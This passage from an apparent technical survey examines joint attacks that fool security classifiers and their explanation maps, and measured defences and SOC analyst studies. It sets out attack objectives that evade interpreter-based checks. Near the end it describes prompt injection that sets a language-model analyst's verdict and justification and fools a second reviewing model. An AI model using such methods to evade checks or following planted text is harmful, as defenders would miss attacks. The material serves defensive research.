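Here $k$ is the number of interpreters and $\bar m_i$ is the scaled map of interpreter $i$. The score is 0 if all the maps agree, and it never exceeds 2. LIME and SHAP ranked features in nearly unrelated orders on ordinary intrusion data, so a high score does not necessarily mean an attack. The defender would have to learn which scores are normal for each verdict.

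Even then, the score can miss an attack. In the three-feature detector, the scaled maps of the original malware are $(0.29, 0.21, -0.5)$ for the gradient and $(0.57, 0.43, 0)$ for Shapley values, so their disagreement is $S=1$. The attack changes the verdict and both maps, which become $(0, 0, -1)$ and $(0.29, 0.21, -0.5)$, but $S$ is still 1.

The Shapley map still shows the permission to read messages. A rule that reopens a case whenever any interpreter gives an incriminating feature a high score would catch this app, but it would raise more false alarms with each interpreter added. SHLIME instead multiplies the maps, so one fooled interpreter can remove a feature from the result.

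### What the detection tests found

Abdukhamidov and colleagues trained a detector to recognise attacked images from pairs of maps. They built the attacked images against one interpreter, computed one map with that interpreter and another with a second interpreter, and stacked the two maps like the colour channels of a picture. A pretrained image network extracted features from the stack, and a set of decision trees used them to classify the image as ordinary or attacked. The detector doesn't need the original image, which a defender rarely has.

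Each experiment used 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 attacked images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. In a second version, the detector also received the product of the two maps.

| Interpreters | Two maps | Two maps and their product |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, class activation map | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| Gradient saliency, MASK | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Class activation map, MASK | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Gradient saliency, RTS | 76.2% | 74.4% |
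| Class activation map, RTS | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| MASK, RTS | 70.1% | 71.4% |

Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the detector used gradient saliency, class activation maps and MASK together. The three trios that included RTS reached 83.8% to 86.1%, and each did worse than the pair left after removing RTS. An extra map can't remove information, so either the detector had too few examples to use it well or images built against RTS are harder to recognise.

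Abdukhamidov and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a detector that uses a single map, so it is unclear how much the second interpreter contributes. A single map might have been enough to detect some of these attacks. In their rerun of ADV2, for example, the attack on MASK produced maps very different from the originals.

Even with 97.5% accuracy, the detector would raise far more false alarms than correct ones where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were attacks and the detector had the same error rate on ordinary and attacked inputs, it would catch about 98 attacks and raise about 2,500 false alarms.

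### An attacker who targets every interpreter

An attacker who knows the ensemble can give each interpreter its own term in the ADV2 objective:

$$\min_{x^*}\; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x^*),c_t\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(m_j(x^*),m_{j,t}\big)$$

Here $m_{j,t}$ is the map the attacker wants from interpreter $j$. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abdukhamidov and colleagues ran this attack, so the detection rates above apply only to an attacker who targets a single interpreter. Feature squeezing also seemed effective until the attacker accounted for it.

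The computation needed to produce all the maps seems unlikely to deter attackers, though Abdukhamidov and colleagues expect it to. In their own timings on ResNet-50, ADV2's average times against the four interpreters add up to about four minutes per image. The search could take longer if the goals conflict, but a malware author can wait.

An ensemble of interpreters might work better on data with few features. A traffic record with 20 features gives the attacker at most 20 values to adjust, while three interpreters would produce 60 scores to control. The attacker doesn't need to match every score exactly, but with so few values to adjust is less likely to find a change that fools the classifier and all three interpreters.

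The defender could also keep the choice of interpreter secret. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, count at least 150 explanation methods and note that a defender could pick one at random. The attacker's task is easier than that number suggests, because many of the methods are similar. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say their attack on gradient saliency extends to several other gradient-based methods. Analysts would also have to know what an ordinary map looks like for every method in the pool.

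### Training the interpreter to react

Zhang and colleagues did test a second defence, adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), which retrains the interpreter and leaves the classifier alone. They applied it to RTS, the network that draws a map in one pass. Alongside the usual RTS loss, AID uses

$$\ell_{\text{aid}}(\theta)=-\lVert g(x;\theta)-g(\mathcal A(x);\theta)\rVert_1$$

where $g$ is the interpreter with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal A(x)$ is the image that ADV2 makes from $x$. Because of the minus sign, training lowers this loss by pushing the two maps apart. AID alternates between this loss and the usual one, which keeps the maps informative for ordinary images.

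To test the retrained interpreter, they first added random noise to images, at levels that made the classifier misclassify 3% and 30% of the test set. On the misclassified images, its maps changed much more than those of ordinary RTS. They then tested images made with ADV2, for which RTS produced ordinary-looking maps but the retrained version produced visibly altered ones. On unaltered images, the two versions behaved almost identically.

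AID targets $c$ directly. The classifier is as easy to fool as before, but its wrong verdicts should come with unusual maps. The evidence for this is thin. Zhang and colleagues show example maps and say that L1 distances support them, but they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The noise examples are all misclassified images, so they don't show how often a map would change when noise leaves the verdict correct.

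The loss also rewards any difference between the two maps, so AID faces the dilemma between robustness requirements and might not hinder an attacker who copies the map of a benign app. AID needs an interpreter with its own parameters. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients have no such parameters, so changing how their maps respond requires retraining the classifier.

### Training the classifier to keep its maps steady

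Boopathy and colleagues train the classifier, and they push the maps in the opposite direction. Their interpretability-aware training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\big[\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta;x,y)+\gamma\,\tilde D(x,x')\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered input. The second penalises the difference between the maps of $x$ and an altered input $x'$, for the correct class and for a weighted sum over the wrong ones. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.01.

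They tried two ways of choosing $x'$. Int searches for the change that alters the maps most, and Int2 searches for the change that increases the classification error most. Neither trains the classifier to label $x'$ correctly, so any resistance to wrong verdicts comes from the maps.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200-step PGD attacks. During training, each pixel could change by at most 8 brightness levels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked inputs.

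| Training | No attack | Up to 8 levels | Up to 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| TRADES | 76.5% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Int, correct class's map only | 68.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Int | 73.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 68.0% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

Keeping the maps steady for both classes made the classification harder to change, as the two-class bound predicts. Keeping only the correct class's map steady barely helped. Int and Int2 did better than adversarial training at the training limit here, but not on handwritten digits, where adversarial training kept 89.0% accuracy and Int2 kept 84.5%. On a restricted set of ImageNet photographs, Int's accuracy without an attack was 66.0%, compared with 79.0% for adversarial training.

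Boopathy and colleagues also tested attacks that try to change the map without changing the verdict. On the digits, the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps was −0.085 after ordinary training, 0.857 after adversarial training and 0.918 after Int2. So adversarial training alone made the maps much steadier, even though its loss has no term for them.

The worrying case for an explanation check is a classifier with steady maps but unreliable verdicts. The one-class version came close to this on the digits, where it raised the map correlation to 0.692 but had only 12.5% accuracy under PGD.

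Noppel and Wressnegger warn that training a model to give chosen explanations resembles the attacks that manipulate explanations, so the model may learn to produce the desired map without changing how it reaches its verdict. The backdoor in the Android detector used a loss that guides explanations in this way. The improved accuracy of Int and Int2 suggests that they changed more than the explanation maps.

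Abdukhamidov and colleagues trained a network with the same kind of map penalty and recommend it as a defence against their own attack. With this training, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 68.5% without an attack and rose from 8.5% to 28.0% under attack at 8 levels. Both studies measure wrong verdicts and changed maps separately, so they don't show how often one input causes both.

### The 2026 comparison

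Hahnemann and colleagues tested joint attacks. They trained three copies of ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, and each labelled at least 91.57% of test images correctly. They used GradCAM as the interpreter. GradCAM is a version of class activation maps that weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score, which lets it explain any convolutional network.

The paper lists five existing defences. Three are forms of adversarial training: PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. PGD-AT trains on PGD images with their correct labels, and MART gives more weight to images the network is unsure about. The other two, ATEX and CRC, are designed to keep the explanation maps stable, and train on altered images that are not the worst an attacker could find. The results also include a sixth method, RAR, which combines adversarial training with a penalty on changes in the map.

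The three new extensions add the explanation to PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. The simplest, X-PGD-AT, minimises

$$\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f_\theta(x^*),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(m_\theta(x^*),m_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta'$ is the network before defensive training, $x^*$ is an attacked image, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between two maps. RAR compares only maps from the network in training, so a network could satisfy RAR's map penalty by giving every image the same map. Using the map from $\theta'$ as the reference prevents this.

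The attacks had white-box access and could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Hahnemann and colleagues first had to find an effective way to force a wrong verdict while preserving the map. Increasing the error on the correct class left an undefended network with 62.8% accuracy, because the verdict part of the objective overwhelmed the map part. Aiming for a random wrong class reduced accuracy to 0.9%, and aiming for the most likely wrong class reduced it to zero. Testing with only the first attack would have made the undefended network seem fairly robust.

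The main tests used the strongest version of the attack, tuned separately for each defended network and run for 500 steps. The classifier's verdict usually changed early, but controlling the explanation map took at least 200 steps. Repeating the full evaluation would take about 16,320 GPU hours, or nearly two years on one GPU.

The table gives averages under the explanation-preserving attack. The last column shows how far the attack moved the map, as a mean squared difference.

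| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Change in map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.017 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.016 |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.017 |
| X-PGD-AT | 75.0% | 36.7% | 0.012 |
| X-TRADES | 80.3% | 31.8% | 0.009 |
| X-MART | 71.6% | 38.2% | 0.019 |
| RAR | 76.3% | 34.3% | 0.015 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 2.6% | 0.008 |
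| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 0.030 |

Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to between 31% and 38%. Its extensions did about equally well, while ATEX and CRC hardly helped. Assuming the attack never corrected a wrong verdict, it still flipped 49% of the verdicts that the MART model got right without an attack, compared with 54% for PGD-AT and 61% for TRADES.

In the last column, a low number is good news if the attacker wants to change the map. Here the attacker wants to keep it, so a low number means success. The undefended network's score of 0.000 is the attacker's best possible result. The defended networks' maps changed slightly more, but probably not enough to notice. In a separate part of the study, seven people judged whether attacked maps were close to a target map, and the cutoff that best fitted their judgements for a square target was 0.084. (The averages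 include images whose verdict did not change, so the maps of successful attacks may have moved further.)

Adversarial training therefore protects by reducing wrong verdicts, which lowers $s$ in the formula above, rather than by making the maps more revealing. An analyst who sees one of the remaining wrong verdicts gets little help from comparing its map with the original.

This protection also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. If all mistakes are equally bad, PGD-AT and MART classify more inputs correctly than the undefended network only if at least 31% of inputs are attacks. For TRADES, the threshold is 28%. A missed attack can be worse than a false alarm, which would lower these thresholds, but the loss of accuracy is still large for a system that is rarely attacked.

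### When the attacker wants a different map

Hahnemann and colleagues also tested dual attacks that aimed for both a wrong verdict and a map showing a square. On undefended networks, 99.8% of the maps were close enough to the square to count as fooled. That share fell to at most 0.1% after ordinary adversarial training, but only to 31.1% with CRC and 22.2% with ATEX. Accuracy under this attack was between 31.5% and 38.0% for the three ordinary methods, almost the same as under the explanation-preserving attack.

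So the attacker could still change many verdicts but could no longer choose the map, which stayed close to the original. This might help a malware analyst more than someone looking at photographs, because a preserved map can reveal disguised malware. In that case, adversarial training could raise $c$ as well as lower $s$. However, a square is unlike any map the network normally produces, so the map of a typical benign app might be easier for an attacker to reproduce.

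The extensions did worse than ordinary adversarial training against dual attacks, with accuracies of 26.0% to 29.5%. Part of this gap reflects a different trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on attacked ones. X-TRADES, for example, was 1.6 points more accurate than TRADES without an attack and 2.3 points less accurate with one.

X-PGD-AT and RAR failed most clearly against attacks that changed only the map. Although both were trained against exactly this attack, it still produced the square in 99.9% and 98.3% of cases, respectively, compared with at most 0.3% for the three ordinary methods. Training with the ordinary methods was also about six times faster, taking 91 to 96 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 589 to 607 for the extensions.

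Hahnemann and colleagues say it is still unclear why ordinary adversarial training protects the maps so well. The theory of Lin and colleagues suggests a possible reason, because it links the stability of explanations to the stability of the classifier. The theory covers only interpreters that remove features, but adversarial training could have a similar effect on GradCAM.

Adversarial training may help even when the defender doesn't know which explanation map an attacker wants to produce. Networks trained against attacks that made the map highlight the left half of the image also resisted attacks that made it highlight the right half, and vice versa. Training against one kind of attack often helped against others, but training against attacks that changed only the map did little to protect the classifier's verdict from attacks that targeted it.

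### Would these defences work for malware?

All these tests used images. Of the security studies described earlier, the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to testing an explanation-based defence, but its attacks on the traffic detector targeted only the classifier.

The biggest obstacle to applying the image results to security classifiers is the limit on the attacker's changes. Adversarial training protects a classifier against the kinds of changes used in training, but that protection can drop abruptly beyond them. In Boopathy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, adversarial training kept accuracy at 89.0% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the limit used in training, but accuracy was only 1.0% when the limit was 0.35. With Int2, accuracy fell less, from 84.5% to 55.5%.

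A malware author has no such pixel limit, so training would have to cover whatever can be added to an app without breaking it. Hardening an Android classifier did not stop the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues.

The methods tested on images may also need replacing for security classifiers. GradCAM requires convolutional layers, which the Android detector of Warnecke and colleagues lacks. Gradient-based adversarial training doesn't apply directly to XGBoost, whose score is flat almost everywhere. A defender could use other interpreters and other ways to generate attacks, but the image results wouldn't show how well that combination works.

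A detector with two classes might lose less accuracy than these ten-class image networks, but even a small loss can produce many more false alarms. If a scanner checks a million benign files a day, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% would increase daily false alarms from 1,000 to 10,000. Analysts would have less time to examine each map, which could lower $c$ even if the maps became more informative.

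## What is known about analysts and deployed systems

A joint attack makes the classifier label a file "benign" and produce an attribution map that seems to justify the label. Manipulating the map helps the attacker only if someone looks at it. Most work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks, starts with an alert, and a benign verdict normally doesn't raise one.

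Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent classifies suspicious emails that employees report and writes a short justification for each verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts don't spend time on them. An attacker who gets a phishing email past the agent therefore gains nothing from a convincing justification.

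### When someone does look

A file that a classifier labels benign can still reach an analyst if something else about it looks suspicious. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added SHAP explanations to a classifier for PDF files and macros that a team of 11 analysts was already using. Over 79 days, analysts escalated 17 of 2,834 alerts for closer investigation. The classifier had labelled 11 of those 17 files benign. The team's systems used several overlapping alert criteria, and accurate detectors often disagreed about the files that reached analysts.

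A harmless-looking explanation map could influence the decision on such a file, but analysts opened the explanation for only two of the 11 benign verdicts. They agreed with the classifier on ten of the 11, and the other was still under investigation when the data ended.

The people who maintain a classifier might also use its explanation maps. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three maintainers and found that they look for wrong predictions and borderline cases, decide what each file is, and choose which ones to add to the training data. A misleading map could therefore do lasting harm if it led a maintainer to label malware as benign and the classifier then learned from it. Maintainers also examine the file itself and other records, so they would not choose a label from the map alone.

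Otherwise, a joint attack matters mainly if the defender audits a sample of benign verdicts, sends borderline ones to a person, or automatically checks the explanation of every benign verdict.

### How many items a check would flag

If a scanner returns a million benign verdicts a day and 100 of them are for successful attacks, a daily random audit of 1,000 verdicts would include one of these attacks about every ten days. The audit would miss nearly all of the attacks, whatever their explanation maps looked like.

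An automatic check could cover all million verdicts. Let $r$ be the share of benign verdicts that are attacks, $c$ the share of those attacks that the check catches, and $u$ the share of correct benign verdicts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged items that are attacks is

$$\frac{cr}{cr+u(1-r)}$$

If the check catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of correct verdicts, it flags 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless items, so only one flagged item in 112 is an attack. For half of them to be attacks, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. The traffic detector of Sharma and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.45% of unaltered inputs. At that rate, there would be about 4,500 false flags a day here. All of this assumes that the attackers have not tried to control the map.

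Analysts in Bono's study who worked without the agent averaged 2.4 minutes per harmless email. (The published table gives the unit as seconds, but only minutes fit its total for 25 emails.) At that speed, reviewing the 10,000 items flagged each day would take 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts. A SOC typically has 2 to 10 staff, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). Many SOCs already have more alerts than they can handle. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day, 62% of which analysts ignore.

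Checking only borderline verdicts keeps the number of false flags manageable. If 2% of the million daily items are close to the threshold, a 1% false-flag rate produces about 200 false flags a day. An attacker could avoid this check by aiming for a more confident benign verdict, but that requires a larger change in the score. If the interpreter is complete and its baseline is fixed, the map must also change more.

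### How closely analysts read explanations

The new tool that Nyre-Yu and colleagues installed hardly changed the analysts' habits. They opened an explanation in two of nine escalated cases before its launch and in two of eight afterwards. The tool was inside a menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training, so analysts might have used a better-designed tool more. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that working out why one detector raised an alert is often not the quickest way to judge it. The analysts could look at the file itself and at displays built around their own requests.

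Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature scores during live work. They wanted concrete evidence, such as a known malicious domain, and a recommended next step. Participants also said they would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported. This is a stated attitude, not measured behaviour, but an attacker with a plausible explanation could exploit it.

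Explanations may be becoming a larger part of analysts' work. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes a study based on 32 interviews with security professionals. It found that analysts now judge fewer cases, which AI has selected, but each comes with dense supporting information. The study's term for this is "explanation load".

People read quickly even in an experiment built around explanations. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify 16 simulated alerts each as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. They had help from an AI recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation.

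| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Two or three sentences of prose | 71% | 16.7 s |
| Counterfactual (what would change the verdict) | 78% | 21.2 s |
| Confidence display with optional prose | 82% | 19.1 s |

The kind of explanation made a clear difference, although the gap between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Participants always had an explanation, so the study can't show whether having one improves decisions. It also didn't test attribution maps or manipulated explanations.

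The counterfactual result is still interesting for malware because, in the three-feature detector described earlier, a counterfactual would point the analyst to the harmless feature that hides the malicious ones.

To catch a wrong verdict from its map, an analyst also has to know what the right reasons would be. Moosmann and colleagues tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC, using six cases built from the SOC's own alarms. The analysts decided whether each alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. They judged the alarm correctly in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither experience nor self-confidence predicted who explained the alarms correctly.

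The alarms did not include attribution maps, which might have helped the analysts find the cause. But an analyst who can't find the cause without a map would have trouble noticing that the map points to the wrong one.

### Do explanations make wrong verdicts more convincing?

Bono's trial comes closest to testing this with a disguised attack. In it, 167 security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group of 56 saw the Microsoft agent's verdicts and could open its justifications, while a control group of 52 worked without AI.

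The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors himself. For a malicious email, he changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached the justification from a similar harmless email. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the justification from a genuine one. This resembles a dual attack that copies the explanation of a benign input, except that Bono changed the outputs directly.

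| Email and agent's verdict | Correct with the agent | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, wrongly labelled harmless | 54% | 83% |

The last row matters most for a joint attack. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% in the control group. When the verdict was "malicious", the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

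The trial can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict, because no group saw verdicts alone. The justification was in a separate text file, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it. The analysts had also been told that 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts were correct, which gave them a good reason to trust it. The order of the emails may also have contributed. The group with the agent saw the emails labelled malicious first, so the disguised email always appeared among harmless ones. The control group saw the emails in random order.

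Even so, more than half of the analysts caught the disguised email. They had its text, screenshots and links to examine, so they didn't depend on the agent's account of it. An analyst looking at a compiled program has no evidence as easy to read.

Bono concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless, because they tend to agree with it. Based on the same figures, another option for an audit is to hide the agent's verdict and justification from reviewers, which would catch more attacks but create much more work. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 emails labelled harmless, 100 of which are malicious. At the rates in the table, reviewers without the agent's output would catch 83 of the malicious emails and wrongly flag about 3,470 harmless ones. Reviewers who saw the output would catch 54 and wrongly flag about 1,390.

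Other studies also suggest that readable explanations can encourage too much trust. In Rajhans's experiment, novices sometimes accepted prose explanations uncritically. Outside security, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on a study in which 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals deferred more to an AI recommendation when it came with a narrative explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong.

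These results are about prose, and a ranked list of features may be less persuasive. But that difference may not last, because *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using language models to translate feature scores into terms that analysts use. If an attacker has manipulated the scores, the language model could turn them into a fluent argument for the wrong verdict.

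### Making a true alert look false

An attacker who can't get a benign verdict may instead use a prediction-preserving attack to get the alert dismissed. This fits SOC work better than a joint attack does, because analysts already review alerts and expect many to be false.

*PROVEX* (2025) suggests what such an attacker would imitate. It explains the alerts of an intrusion detector that analyses records of how programs, files and network connections interact. In one period, the detector flagged rare but harmless events, such as a maintenance process behaving unusually. The explanations correctly showed why the detector raised these false alarms, highlighting activity that was "somewhat unusual" but not malicious.

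An analyst who has seen many explanations like these may learn to close their alerts quickly. If an attacker could make real malicious activity produce the same kind of explanation, the analyst might close that alert too. None of these user studies tested whether this happens. Bono's analysts confirmed 88% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts, but the justifications they saw were genuine. Mia and Pritom's near-zero success rates suggest that changing the input alone may not give an attacker enough control over the explanation.

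### What real attackers do

None of the studies discussed here documents a criminal or state attacker manipulating a security classifier's explanation. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most of the studies weren't designed to find such attacks. A successful attack would also be hard to recognise, since the defender would see a benign verdict with an ordinary-looking explanation.

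More evidence is available about evading the classifier alone, and it suggests that attackers prefer simpler methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade intrusion detection. It argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes an earlier statement that "real attackers don't compute gradients."

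These statements don't rule out attacks that search through repeated queries. But a joint attack needs at least as much preparation as evasion alone, and usually more. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 70 publications and found that most proposed attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model and the interpreter. It lists AI developers and malicious insiders among those who could carry out these attacks.

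*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines published cases of "real-world" attacks on machine learning, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some were non-malicious tests by academics, in realistic settings or on production systems. These tests show that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal would choose it.

Attackers also face defences other than the classifier. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, who generally wanted machine learning used alongside traditional detection rules. A disguised file would then have to avoid the rules as well, although the practitioners considered rules easier to evade. Few considered resistance to adversarial attacks a key factor when choosing a tool. False positives worried them much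 more, and some feared that explanations would mislead analysts or give them too much to read.

Checking the explanation could still be useful if most attackers ignore it. A blind change that happens to flip the classifier's verdict may produce an unusual explanation map, as ordinary evasion did in several of the detection experiments. The check would work because attackers had no reason to plan for it, which could change if many products adopted the check.

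### When one model writes both the verdict and the explanation

When a classifier is paired with a separate interpreter such as SHAP, a joint attack has to control the output of both. A language model acting as an analyst gives a verdict and then writes its own reasons for it. An attacker who gets it to call a file harmless will usually also get an explanation of why the file is harmless, without a separate attack, so the explanation is not an independent check on the verdict.

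One of the agent outputs that Bono reproduces shows how this could help an attacker. The agent judged a marketing email harmless partly because of its branding and unsubscribe options, and the author of a phishing email can add both. If these features lead the model to judge the phishing email harmless, they also become its justification, and an analyst who reads that justification will find that the email does contain them.

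An attacker can also use prompt injection, placing text in a file or email that instructs the model what to conclude. If the model follows the text, the same few words may change both its verdict and its explanation.

A defender could use a second language model to review the first one's reasoning, but the second may make the same mistake if it reads the same planted text. A reviewer that never reads that text, such as a conventional classifier that uses the file's measured features, would be harder to fool in the same way.
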